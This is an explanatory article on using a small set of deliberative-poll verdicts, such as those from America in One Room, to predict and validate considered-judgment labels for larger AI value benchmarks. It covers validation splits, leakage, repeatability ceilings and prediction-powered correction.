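# Predicting deliberated verdicts on new items from a deliberated sample

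## What is being predicted, and why anyone would want to

Predicting deliberated verdicts means estimating what people would conclude about a question if they had time to study and discuss it, based on the conclusions that deliberating people have reached on other questions. The problem comes up in building benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with reference answers that researchers use to score AI systems. Suppose a team is assembling a benchmark of 2,000 questions about values, such as whether a country should take in fewer refugees or whether a chatbot may tell jokes that some people find offensive. These questions have no answer key, so the team wants people to answer them. It would prefer considered answers to first reactions, but its budget covers deliberation on only 200 questions. The team could publish a benchmark of just those 200, or it could use their outcomes to train or correct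 a statistical or language model, have the model answer the other 1,800, and treat its answers as if people had given them. Whether that is justified depends on how closely the model's answers match what people would have concluded after deliberating.

An *item* is one question, case or proposal on which the team wants a verdict. A *deliberated verdict* is the judgment a person or group gives on an item after information, reflection and usually discussion. The 200 items that people actually deliberate on are the *deliberated subset*, and a model's estimate for any of the other 1,800 is a *predicted verdict*. To test these estimates, the team has to keep some real deliberations away from the model. Each of these is a *held-out deliberation* and comes out of the same budget of 200.

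### How a deliberated verdict differs from a survey answer

Surveying people on all 2,000 items would be cheap, but the usual objection is that most people have given most public questions little thought. One voter among millions has almost no influence on policy and therefore little reason to study it, a condition political scientists call rational ignorance. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* in the 1980s to try to find out what the same people would say if they did study it. Organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

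America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas from September 19 to 22, 2019, shows what this involves. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the survey organization NORC recruited 526 registered voters from across the US, plus a control group of 844. Before seeing any material from the project, the participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The proposals covered immigration, the economy and taxes, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The briefing materials, vetted by experts with opposing views, gave arguments for and against each proposal. Over the weekend the participants alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 and plenary sessions, each lasting 90 minutes. In the plenary sessions, panels of competing experts answered questions that the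 groups had agreed on. Moderators kept their opinions to themselves, and there were no votes or shows of hands. Just before going home, the participants rated the proposals again on a confidential questionnaire, which all but three completed. The control group also rated the proposals twice, but without briefing or discussion.

*America in One Room*, the organizers' executive summary, reports that the participants' score on seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point. Many participants also changed their minds. Their support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, rose from 47% to 74%. A benchmark team that stopped at the first questionnaire would have recorded that the proposal lacked majority support. Opinions in the control group barely moved, which suggests that the weekend caused the change, rather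 than the news or answering the same questions twice.

The second questionnaire measures the public's considered judgment, not public opinion in the ordinary sense. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that this judgment is counterfactual. It is what the public would think given a better opportunity to consider the issue, which most people never get. A predicted verdict is thus an estimate of something hypothetical, and the only direct way to check it is to convene another panel. That panel might disagree with an earlier one on the same item, because different people would have different conversations. Such disagreement limits how closely any predictor can agree with real panels, and this limit is called the *repeatability ceiling*.

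The main reason to predict verdicts is that deliberation takes so much time and money. In Dallas, more than 500 people needed a long weekend to get through 47 proposals. At that rate, 200 items would take five such weekends and 2,000 would take 43. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) notes that a single deliberated label can take hours of human work even without travel and hotels. Labels also become outdated, so a team that wants 2,000 current items will not find them in past polls. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a test of chatbots' influence on opinion built from past deliberative polls, uses 65 proposals from four polls, although the Stanford laboratory that runs the polls has conducted more than 150. It leaves out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant information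 had changed since the most recent poll.

### Four possible targets

Some deliberative bodies produce a verdict themselves. A citizens' jury of up to two dozen people, for instance, tries to agree on a recommendation. A deliberative poll makes no group decision. It yields several hundred private ratings per item, and the benchmark team has to decide what to compute from them. A model could predict one person's final answer, the group's average (as a mean rating or the percentage in favor), or a single binary label such as "a majority supports this." It could also predict the *opinion shift*, the post-deliberation answer minus the pre-deliberation answer, for a person or for the group average.

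Skill at one of these does not carry over to the others. The table compares two predictors with the organizers' figures for overall support on four proposals from America in One Room. One is the *no-change baseline*, which predicts that opinion after deliberation equals opinion before it. The other is an invented model.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opinion shift | No-change baseline | Invented model |
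|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 54% | 39% | −15 | 54% | 49% |
| Reduce the number of refugees | 37% | 22% | −15 | 37% | 5% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 47% | 74% | +27 | 47% | 51% |
| Enroll everyone in a more generous Medicare | 48% | 40% | −8 | 48% | 20% |

If the target is the binary label, the invented model puts all four proposals on the correct side of 50%, while the no-change baseline gets only two right. The model is slightly worse than the baseline at predicting the group average, with an average error of 17.5 percentage points against about 16. For the opinion shift, it gets every direction right but the sizes wrong, and it predicts the smallest shift for the trade agreement, where opinion moved most.

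The majority switched sides on two of these four proposals, which is unusual. The executive summary gives overall support before and after deliberation for 22 proposals, and only three crossed 50%. Because deliberation usually leaves the majority on the same side, a model can score well on binary labels without modeling deliberation at all.

The label also depends on the rule chosen for turning ratings into a verdict. Fishkin and colleagues report that Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to come back legally fell from 79% to 40%, yet the mean Republican rating after deliberation was 5.32, a little above the midpoint. The verdict of these Republicans is therefore no if the rule requires majority support, but yes if it requires a mean above the midpoint. For most benchmarks, it seems wiser to predict the mean or the percentage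 and derive the label from that, so that readers can see how close the verdict was.

A prediction can be right about a group's average and wrong about the individuals in it. If one participant moves from 3 to 7 and another from 7 to 3, the average stays at 5, so the no-change baseline is exactly right about the group and four points wrong about each person. Something similar happens in real polls. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined two online deliberative polls run in collaboration with Meta, with 71 and 44 opinion questions. For each question they computed Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of participant pairs that kept their order between the two surveys minus the share that swapped. A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places. The median was 0.25 in the first poll and 0.33 in the second. A τ of 0.25 means that only about 62 pairs in 100 kept their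 order.

The control groups, who had no briefing or discussion, scored 0.30 and 0.39, not much higher. A good deal of the reshuffling therefore appears even when people just answer the same survey twice, and any model of individual final answers has to handle that noise as well as any effect of deliberation. Quick individual judgments are hard to predict too. *Agree or Disagree* treats predicting individuals and predicting groups as separate tasks, using more than 100,000 crowdsourced judgments on over 2,000 assertions. Its best results for individuals were only slightly better than always guessing the majority answer.

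An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues shows that a method can predict one of the targets better than another. They had Americans discuss policy proposals with a chatbot and compared the changes in their views with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The average shifts were positively correlated. But deliberation had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, while the chatbot conversations left it roughly unchanged. Someone who used such conversations to forecast deliberation would learn a little about which way opinion moves but would overestimate how divided people remain.

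### Three routes to a prediction

The most direct method is to fit a model to the text of the 200 deliberated items and their verdicts, then apply it to the remaining 1,800. This is similar to training a *reward model*, which learns from human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new text. A model trained on only 200 examples may not learn much about subjects that none of them cover. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides some evidence for this concern. It describes a judge model trained on human ratings from ten deliberation topics and tested on new questions, including one about banning cellphones in schools. Agreement with human raters dropped sharply on the new questions, and fine-tuning a stronger base model, GPT-4.1, on the same topics did not eliminate the drop. The ratings were not deliberated verdicts, so the result doesn't transfer directly,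 but it suggests that a team should spread its 200 items over as many topics as it can.

A second approach starts from cheap answers and corrects them. The team surveys people quickly on all 2,000 items, looks at how the deliberated verdicts differ from the quick answers on the 200, and uses that difference to adjust the rest:

predicted verdict = quick answer + predicted opinion shift

The last term is the difficult one. The simplest correction, adding the same average shift to every item, would leave every prediction close to the no-change baseline, because the shifts in the table (−15, −15, +27 and −8) average about −3. A useful correction has to vary with the item or with the people answering.

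An older version of this idea uses no deliberated items. The researcher estimates by regression how people's preferences vary with their political knowledge, then calculates what everyone would say if they were well informed. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared such estimates with a deliberative poll of the same respondents and found the two broadly similar. Political awareness strongly affected individual preferences, but the effects tended to cancel out across people. Aggregate preferences therefore changed modestly on most issues and substantially on a significant minority, where a correction would be worthwhile. Evans and colleagues proposed a comparable approach for single judgments, using many fast answers and a few slow ones.

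The remaining route is to simulate the discussion with *persona agents*, language models prompted to answer as a person with a given profile. The agents read the briefing, may argue with one another, and vote. This approach is attractive because it needs a deliberated subset only for checking, and people already use simulated citizens to produce labels. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a simulated citizens' assembly in which agents with profiles drawn from census data each vote for one of two outcomes, and the share of votes becomes a model's training target. The agents vote question by question, without a discussion stage. Where researchers have compared persona agents with real deliberative polls, the agents have done poorly. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) found that five models got the opinion shift wrong in different ways. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated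 Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found that agents built from real respondents' records failed to match either the starting opinions or the later changes.

A team could also combine the routes, for example by using a simulated shift as an input to the correction formula and fitting its weight to the 200 real outcomes.

### Which parts have been tried

No published study appears to have carried out all four steps: deliberating on a sample of items, training or correcting a model on the outcomes, labeling the remaining items, and checking those labels against fresh deliberations. The existing evidence covers the steps separately, and it is incomplete for each one.

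Researchers have predicted people's answers on new items, but those answers were given without deliberation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, uses data from an online experiment in Brazil to test whether a "digital twin," a language model fitted to one citizen, can predict that citizen's preferences on proposals he or she has not yet evaluated. The two comparisons with deliberative polls above checked simulations against real deliberations on policy questions, but their agents had not learned from the outcomes of other deliberations. In a similar check on small groups, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 held-out human groups, giving each agent the answer that one participant had held before discussion. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human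 groups did, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the comparisons that put people and agents on a more equal footing. The task was a logic puzzle with a correct answer, so it is hard to say how large the gap would be on a question about refugees or the minimum wage.

Part of the missing test would take very little work. Stanford University has posted the overall and party-by-party results of America in One Room, and, as Wali and Tayyab point out, the full dataset is free to download from Harvard's data archive. Anyone could hold out ten of the 47 proposals, fit a model to the other 37, and compare its predictions with what the participants concluded. But 47 proposals from a single weekend are not much data for a model that has to label 1,800 items, and the held-out proposals would share their topics and participants with the rest.

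## How to test predictions against deliberations the model has not seen

A test score applies only to items that are about as unfamiliar to the model as the test items were. A test on ten withheld proposals from America in One Room, for example, would not show how well a model predicts verdicts on a subject that nobody discussed there, or on a question raised three years later. A team therefore has to decide which kind of new item it needs to predict before it splits its data.

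### What to withhold

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, illustrates the point with brain recordings. A model may do well on new recordings from patients who were in its training data and worse on new patients, so anyone who plans to use it on new patients must keep all of the test patients' recordings out of training. A model used to label a benchmark will be applied to new items, so its test items must likewise be kept out of training.

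The simplest split withholds random pairs of a person and an item. In Dallas, 523 people completed the final questionnaire on 47 proposals, which makes about 24,600 pairs. If a team withholds a random tenth of them, about 470 final ratings of every proposal remain in the training data. Those ratings already give the group's verdict on each proposal, so the model only has to estimate how individuals differ from it. A high score would be no evidence that the model can predict the verdict on a proposal nobody has deliberated on.

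Splitting by person has a similar limit. For *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK which of two hypothetical candidates would represent them better in a citizens' assembly. They fitted models to the choices of 85% of the respondents and tested them on the other 15%, repeating this for 20 splits. Their best model predicted about 74% of the choices for a general-purpose assembly. This tests the model on new respondents, but only on the same kinds of candidates.

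| What the team withholds | What the score measures | What may still be in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random person–item pairs | Filling gaps in a questionnaire | Other people's final answers on the same item |
| Whole items | New items on familiar topics | Related items from the same rooms |
| Whole topics | New subjects | The same participants and event |
| Whole discussion groups | New conversations about familiar items | Other groups' verdicts on the same items |
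| Whole events | New organizers, materials and participants | Similar items from other events |
| Everything after a certain date | Future deliberations | Older verdicts on recurring questions |

If the 200 deliberated items are a random sample of the 2,000, most of the other 1,800 will have close relatives among them, and withholding whole items at random imitates the real task fairly well. Cross-validation estimates performance under one specified way of resampling the data, as *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of drone flight models, points out, so random splits are not wrong in themselves. But a team that took its 200 items from existing polls would face many subjects that none of those items covers, and it should withhold whole topics. Google DeepMind did something similar with clusters of related questions when it tested a model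 that writes consensus statements. For the two new questions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the researchers collected 100 new opinions and recruited another 100 annotators per question. It would be sensible to report scores for both random and topic splits, since a benchmark usually contains some items with close relatives in the sample and some on new subjects.

Discussion groups rarely discuss one item at a time. Hewitt and colleagues describe small groups in the Stanford polls discussing handfuls of related proposals, and the 65 proposals in DeliberationBench fall into 12 topics. Proposals discussed in the same room share a briefing and the same talkative participants. If each room handles its own batch of items, the team should withhold the whole batch. Otherwise the model can learn a room's peculiarities from some of its verdicts and use them to predict the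 others.

Withholding a whole event is stricter still, but four polls allow only four such tests. Splitting by date, which is common in research on predicting court decisions, matters most if the team plans to keep adding items for years without new deliberations.

### How the answers leak

Leakage means that a model gets information in the test that it would not have in use. The obvious case is when the same item, or nearly the same item, appears in both the training data and the test. If the training data include a verdict on a $15 minimum wage and the test includes a $14 minimum wage, the model can copy the verdict. A team should therefore search for near-duplicates and keep each group of them entirely in the training data or entirely in the test.

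Records of the discussion aren't available for new items, because an item that hasn't gone to deliberation has no transcript. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Shaping Our Future, an online deliberation held with 38 US colleges and universities in 2021, to study how opinion changed in each room. Their regression explained 53% of the variation across rooms and agenda items. The strongest predictor was how much support participants expressed while talking, on a scale from 0 to 2. A one-point increase went with a rise of 1.6 points on the 0–10 opinion scale. This result is useful for studying deliberation, but a model that relied on this variable could not label the other 1,800 items, however well it did in testing.

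Published results are a problem specific to language models, because a model may have seen a verdict in training even if the team testing it withholds that verdict. When Jang and colleagues directly asked their six models for the outcome of the real panel the models were simulating, all six named it correctly. The safest test items are therefore deliberations that ended after the model's training cutoff or whose results are unpublished.

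The team's own choices can also cause leakage. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran correct and deliberately flawed versions of the same test on 2,047 datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Rescaling the variables before splitting the data, a standard textbook example of leakage, changed AUC by at most 0.005. Trying several model configurations and reporting the one with the best test score raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and doing the same with random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run) raised it by 0.045. The seed effect vanished once datasets had 5,000 rows, so a deliberated subset of 200 is small enough to be vulnerable. Roth's datasets were tables rather than text, so these numbers may not carry over. Either way, the team can avoid this leakage by using only the training items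 to choose the prompt, model and settings, and then running the final test once.

### Baselines and the skill score

Whether an accuracy of 85% is good depends on what a trivial method would score on the same items. One trivial method is the base rate, which always guesses the most common verdict in the deliberated subset. Another is the no-change baseline, which for binary labels means copying the undeliberated majority. This baseline needs a quick survey, so it has more information than a model that reads only the text of an item. The comparison is still fair because the survey costs far less than a deliberation. The team should also get predictions from the same language model without showing it any deliberated verdicts. If training on the verdicts does not improve those predictions, the deliberations have been useful only for checking them.

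For numerical targets, a skill score expresses the comparison as one number:

skill = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(baseline)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A perfect model scores 1, a model that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On the four America in One Room proposals in the earlier table, the no-change baseline missed by 15, 15, 27 and 8 percentage points, so its MSE is about 311. The invented model missed by 10, 17, 23 and 20 points, so its MSE is about 330 and its skill is 1 − 330/311, or about −0.06.

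Simple rules can be hard to beat. In the experiment by Kalayci and colleagues, choosing the candidate who shared more attributes with the respondent predicted 66.6% of the choices for a general-purpose assembly, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model with eight fitted weights reached 72.5%, and one with 268 coefficients reached 73.8%. The largest model scored 77.2% on the respondents in its training data, which suggests some overfitting. With only 200 deliberated items to train on, a benchmark team has good reason to try the small model first.

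For individual answers, the no-change baseline is too easy to beat. People who give an unusually high rating in one survey tend to give a lower one in the next, partly because some of the first rating was noise. In the larger of the two Meta polls, Goyal and colleagues found a median correlation between a person's first answer and the change that followed of −0.59 among participants and −0.58 in the control group, which did not deliberate. A straight line fitted to the first answers would account for about 35% of the variance in individual opinion shifts among participants and about 34% in the control group. A model therefore has to beat a baseline that moves every answer toward the average by as much as in the control group before we can conclude that it predicts the effects of deliberation on individuals.

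### Close items and changed verdicts

In America in One Room, the majority switched sides on only three of 22 proposals, so copying the majority answer from the first questionnaire would have given the right label 86% of the time. Accuracy on the items where deliberation changed the majority answer is a better test of whether a model has learned anything about deliberation, because copying the earlier majority gets all of those items wrong.

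That figure can mislead too, because a model that always predicts a reversal would score 100% on it. The team should also report how often the model predicted a reversal that didn't happen. If the team holds out 40 items and verdicts change at the same rate as in Dallas, it will have only five or six reversals on which to judge the model.

Nobody knows in advance which of the 1,800 unlabeled items would get a different verdict after deliberation, but a quick survey can identify the close ones. It therefore makes sense to define contested items by their support before deliberation, for example 40% to 60%, and to report accuracy for them separately. If accuracy is 95% on lopsided items and 60% on contested ones, users can apply the right figure to each predicted verdict, which is much more useful than having only the average.

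Opinion on some items stays closely divided even after deliberation. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* describes a workshop in South Korea at which only a slight majority upheld a decision to cover traditional herbal medicine. In another, slightly over 60% opposed fully exempting children from inpatient costs. The size of the majority affects how often two panels would agree. If panels of 101 people were drawn at random from a public that would split 52% to 48% after deliberating, about 66% of the panels would have a majority in favor, so two of them would reach the same verdict only about 55% of the time. With a 60–40 split, two panels would agree about 96% of the time. These figures account for random selection but not for differences between the panels' conversations.

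### The repeatability ceiling

A team can estimate the repeatability ceiling from how often real panels agree. Suppose that two panels deliberate on each of a large number of items and reach the same binary verdict on 80% of them. Assume that every item has a usual verdict, that each panel reaches it with the same probability *p*, and that the panels are independent. They agree when both reach the usual verdict, which has probability *p*², or when both depart from it, which has probability (1 − *p*)². So:

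*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.8

This simplifies to *p*² − *p* + 0.1 = 0, and the solution above one half is *p* = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.89. A predictor that always predicts the usual verdict will match a new panel about 89% of the time. No predictor can do better, because the item contains no information about which panels will depart from the usual verdict.

The ceiling is higher than 80% because both panels can stray from the usual verdict, while an ideal predictor always gives it. Researchers often mistakenly treat the agreement between two people as the most a model can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, trained a simple model on labels from two simulated annotators with noisy judgment. The model's agreement with the annotators averaged an F1 score of 0.67 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.58 between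 the annotators.

The 89% figure depends heavily on *p* being the same for every item, which the Korean workshops make hard to believe. Suppose instead that all panels agree on 60% of items and that their verdicts on the other 40% are coin flips. Two panels would still agree 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but the best possible predictor would also be right only 80% of the time. In general, the ceiling on accuracy is the average, across items, of the probability of the likelier verdict. With 80% agreement, it can be anywhere from 80% to 89%. Repeating the deliberations would not easily show which case holds, because four panels per item would be unanimous on about 62% of items if *p* were constant and on 65% in the coin-flip case, and distinguishing these reliably would take around a thousand items. The vote margins within each panel are probably a better guide to which items are close.

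Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, had a similar problem with a much larger dataset of short texts that people had labeled for emotion. With about 3.4 annotators per text and seven emotion categories, the estimated share of unavoidable errors ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so the same classifier could look far from its limit or already at it. Inoshita also used separate groups of annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier, because otherwise chance variation in the labels would affect the ceiling estimate. A benchmark team should likewise use separate panels for the two purposes.

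Even when the ceiling is correct, a model's score should also be compared with a baseline. If every item had an 89% chance of a yes verdict, two panels would agree about 80% of the time, and a model that answered yes to everything would reach the ceiling. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, discusses how such imbalance affects estimates of reliability and recommends reporting confidence intervals. Suppose a benchmark had a ceiling of 89% and an undeliberated majority that was right 86% of the time, as in Dallas. A model could then beat the majority by at most three percentage points, or about one item in a test set of 40. This is another reason to predict averages rather than binary labels.

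Organizers seldom give two panels the same question. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two citizens' juries in Greater Manchester, of 17 people each, that did get the same question. Both juries followed the same three-day program and heard the same five witnesses. Of the 34 jurors, 33 supported using patient records for research, and 24 of them wanted patients to be able to opt out. The juries gave similar reasons, but one was more strongly in favor of sharing records for public benefit, while the other was more cautious and wanted patients to have more control. They agreed on a yes-or-no label, but a finer scale would have shown a difference. One question cannot establish a rate of agreement, and the shared program and witnesses probably made these juries more alike than two unrelated juries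 would have been.

Repeatability may also depend on the answer format. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), a study of punitive damages, deliberation made already erratic dollar awards even less predictable. If that holds for other open-ended amounts, a team would do better to ask panels for ratings on a bounded scale.

For ratings, the ceiling is a correlation. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models with human ratings of meaning, gives the formula: a model that predicts the true value of every item will correlate with the average human rating at √*R*, where *R* is the reliability of that average. Reliability here is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of raters. It rises with the number of raters *n* according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

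*R*ₙ = *nR*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*₁)

The same arithmetic works for rooms if their errors are independent. Suppose the average ratings from two single rooms correlate at 0.4 across items. The model's predictions can then correlate with a single room's average at no more than √0.4, or 0.63. Having ten rooms discuss every item raises the reliability of their combined average to 0.87 and the maximum correlation to 0.93, but it requires ten times as many discussions.

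### How many items the test really contains

Running one discussion per item would be wasteful, so a team might put 20 groups in 20 rooms and give each group ten of the 200 items. If one persuasive participant makes a room more cautious about everything, all ten verdicts shift together, and a model that gets one of them wrong is likely to get others wrong. The usual correction is the *design effect*, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average:

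design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per room and *ρ* is the correlation between two items from the same room. With ten items per room and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 items carry as much information as about 71 independent ones. For a model with 80% accuracy across all 200 items, the 95% margin of error widens from about 5.5 percentage points to about 9. If the team tests on only four rooms, the 40 items are equivalent to about 14 independent ones, and the margin is roughly 21 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good model from the undeliberated majority.

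The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. At 0.05, the 200 items would count as about 138 independent items, and at 0.5 as only about 36. Baygin and colleagues suggest a cruder rule: count only the units that will be new when the model is used. They count 600 brain recordings from 30 people as 30 units if the claim is about new people. Similarly, a claim about new rooms would have a sample size of 20, the number of rooms.

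The relevant sample size therefore depends on the claim. The regression on Shaping Our Future had 460 data points, each combining a room with an agenda item. They came from 116 rooms but covered only eight agenda items. That is a respectable sample for predicting how another room would react to one of those eight items, but a model predicting verdicts on new items would have only eight examples to learn from.

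Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample by withholding each room in turn, so that every item serves as a test item. It doesn't add new rooms, though, and the usual calculation understates its uncertainty. Across his 2,047 datasets, Roth found that intervals meant to contain the correct value 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time. Computing the intervals by resampling whole rooms, rather than single items, would at least account for the clustering.

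### Can a model stand in for a panel?

Researchers have recently proposed formal tests of whether a model is good enough to replace people, which accuracy and skill scores don't settle. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. Goyal and colleagues used a similar comparison to check the language model that coded their transcripts. The model did at least as well as the omitted person in 94% of 160 comparisons, but these concerned whether a statement supported a proposal, not what a group would conclude.

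The original test requires the same people to label every item, which would be hard to arrange with deliberating panels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and measures whether agreement falls. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. Of 201 model-dataset pairings, 71 passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. A team that chooses its prompt that way needs fresh items for the final test. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while misrepresenting a smaller group of annotators. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which would be essential for a benchmark that reports Democrats and Republicans separately.

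The number of labels is the main obstacle. The newer test also needs at least three human labels per item and often works with about 100 items. If each label is a panel's verdict, that means 300 verdicts, more than a team with a budget for 200 can afford. A cheaper version uses a large deliberative poll and counts each room's average or majority as one label. America in One Room had about 40 rooms, so it could supply about 40 labels for each of its 47 proposals. But those rooms had the same briefing materials and experts, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what a panel convened elsewhere would decide. Passing would also show only that the model is about as good as one typical room of 13 people, whereas the poll's verdict averages all 40 rooms and is much more stable.

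## What statistics allows when predicted verdicts fill in a benchmark

A model too inaccurate to replace a panel can still save a team some deliberations. The team can measure the model's errors on the deliberated items and use them to correct an average over the whole benchmark, such as the share of items that people would find acceptable after deliberating. This correction works even with a poor model, but it does not change the individual labels, which most benchmark users rely on.

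### Correcting an average

The *difference estimator*, which survey statisticians developed in the 1970s, has two terms:

corrected average = mean prediction on all items + mean of (verdict − prediction) on the deliberated items

The mean prediction covers every item, so chance hardly affects it, but it will be too high if the model is too lenient. The second term estimates how lenient the model is. If the team picks the deliberated items at random, the model's average error on them will differ from its average error on the whole benchmark only by chance. The sum of the two terms is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average verdict, however accurate the model is.

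*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) revived the idea for machine learning and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, the new formula is identical to the old one, as Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. But survey statisticians treat the population as fixed, while prediction-powered inference treats the items as a random sample from an unlimited supply. A team that makes claims only about its own 2,000 items can use the survey version, which gives a slightly smaller margin of error.

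Suppose a model labels 1,240 of the 2,000 items (62%) acceptable and the rest unacceptable. The team draws 200 items at random and has panels deliberate on them. The model is wrong on 30 of these, having labeled 23 acceptable that the panels rejected and seven unacceptable that the panels accepted. On balance it overstated the number of acceptable items by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected share is 54%.

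To get the standard error, count an acceptable item as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0. The difference between verdict and prediction is then −1 for 23 items, +1 for seven and 0 for the other 170, and its variance is 30/200 − 0.08², or about 0.144. The standard error is

√((1 − 200/2,000) × 0.144/200) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The factor in parentheses allows for the fact that the team already has verdicts on a tenth of the benchmark. Without the model, the relevant variance is that of the verdicts themselves, about 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248, and the standard error is 3.3 points. Getting it down to 2.5 points without a model would take about 320 deliberated items, so the predictions have saved the team roughly 120 deliberations. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 59%, which leaves open whether most of the items are acceptable.

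The gain comes from adjusting for an unlucky sample. Suppose the model labeled 130 of the 200 sampled items acceptable, which is 65%, compared with 62% of the whole benchmark. The panels accepted 130 − 16 = 114 of the sampled items, or 57%. The sample evidently contained slightly too many acceptable-looking items, so the estimator subtracts three percentage points from the 57%.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a weight that determines how much the predictions count. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 leaves the predictions out. In this example the best weight is about 0.72, which gives a share of about 55% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Reaching that standard error without a model would require deliberating on more than 350 items.

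These calculations assume that the model was not trained on the 200 verdicts used to correct it. A model trained on them would make unusually few errors on them, so the correction would be too small. When Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) reused training data in this way to analyze house prices in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the confidence intervals were too narrow. The team could avoid this with the cross-validation method in Zrnic and Candès (2023), *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, withholding four rooms (40 items) at a time and measuring errors on those items with a model trained on the rest. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more efficient than reserving some labels for training. The calculations also assume independent errors. With the design effect of 2.8 from the earlier example, the standard error would be more than 4 points rather than 2.5.

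### What the correction does to individual labels

If the error rate on the sample holds elsewhere, about 270 of the other 1,800 labels are wrong, though chance could put the number anywhere from about 180 to 360. Because of the repeatability ceiling, a second panel might agree with the model on some of these items. From the correction, the team learns that too many labels are "acceptable" but not which ones are wrong. Flipping 144 randomly chosen "acceptable" labels (8% of the 1,800) would bring the overall share to the right level, but it would fix about 25 errors and introduce about 119 new ones, because only about 18% of the "acceptable" labels are wrong.

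A related method shows the same limitation. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed *design-based supervised learning* for researchers who want to run regressions on labels that come partly from a model. Someone might want to know, for example, whether panels judge jokes about religion more harshly than jokes about politics. The method replaces the label of each deliberated item with

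adjusted value = prediction + (verdict − prediction)/*π*

where *π* is the probability with which the team selected that item for deliberation. The other items keep their predictions. With *π* = 0.1, an item that the model labeled acceptable and a panel rejected gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The large negative number makes up for nine similar errors that the team can expect among the items nobody deliberated on. The 2,000 adjusted values add up to 1,240 − 160 = 1,080, which is 54% again, and a regression on them gives valid results. But a −9 is useless as a label, and Egami and colleagues list the need to classify individual documents among the cases their method does not cover.

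They also show that without the correction, in a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time. In a real dataset on misinformation, a language model was right about 78% of the time, but its estimate of how common misinformation was in the dataset was off by 9 percentage points on average. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed the bias.

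### Scoring an AI system on predicted labels

Wrong labels can do more damage when a team uses the benchmark to score AI systems. Suppose a system gives the answer a panel would have reached on 80% of items, and 85% of the labels are right. With two possible answers, the system matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

measured agreement = 65% + 2 × (share of items on which both are wrong)

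If the system's errors are independent of the label errors, the system and the label are both wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of items, and the measured agreement is 71%. If every label error falls on an item that the system also gets wrong, both are wrong on 15% of items, and the measured agreement is 95%. The system's score could therefore be well below or well above its true accuracy of 80%. On this benchmark a perfect system would score 85%, while a copy of the model that produced the labels would score 100%.

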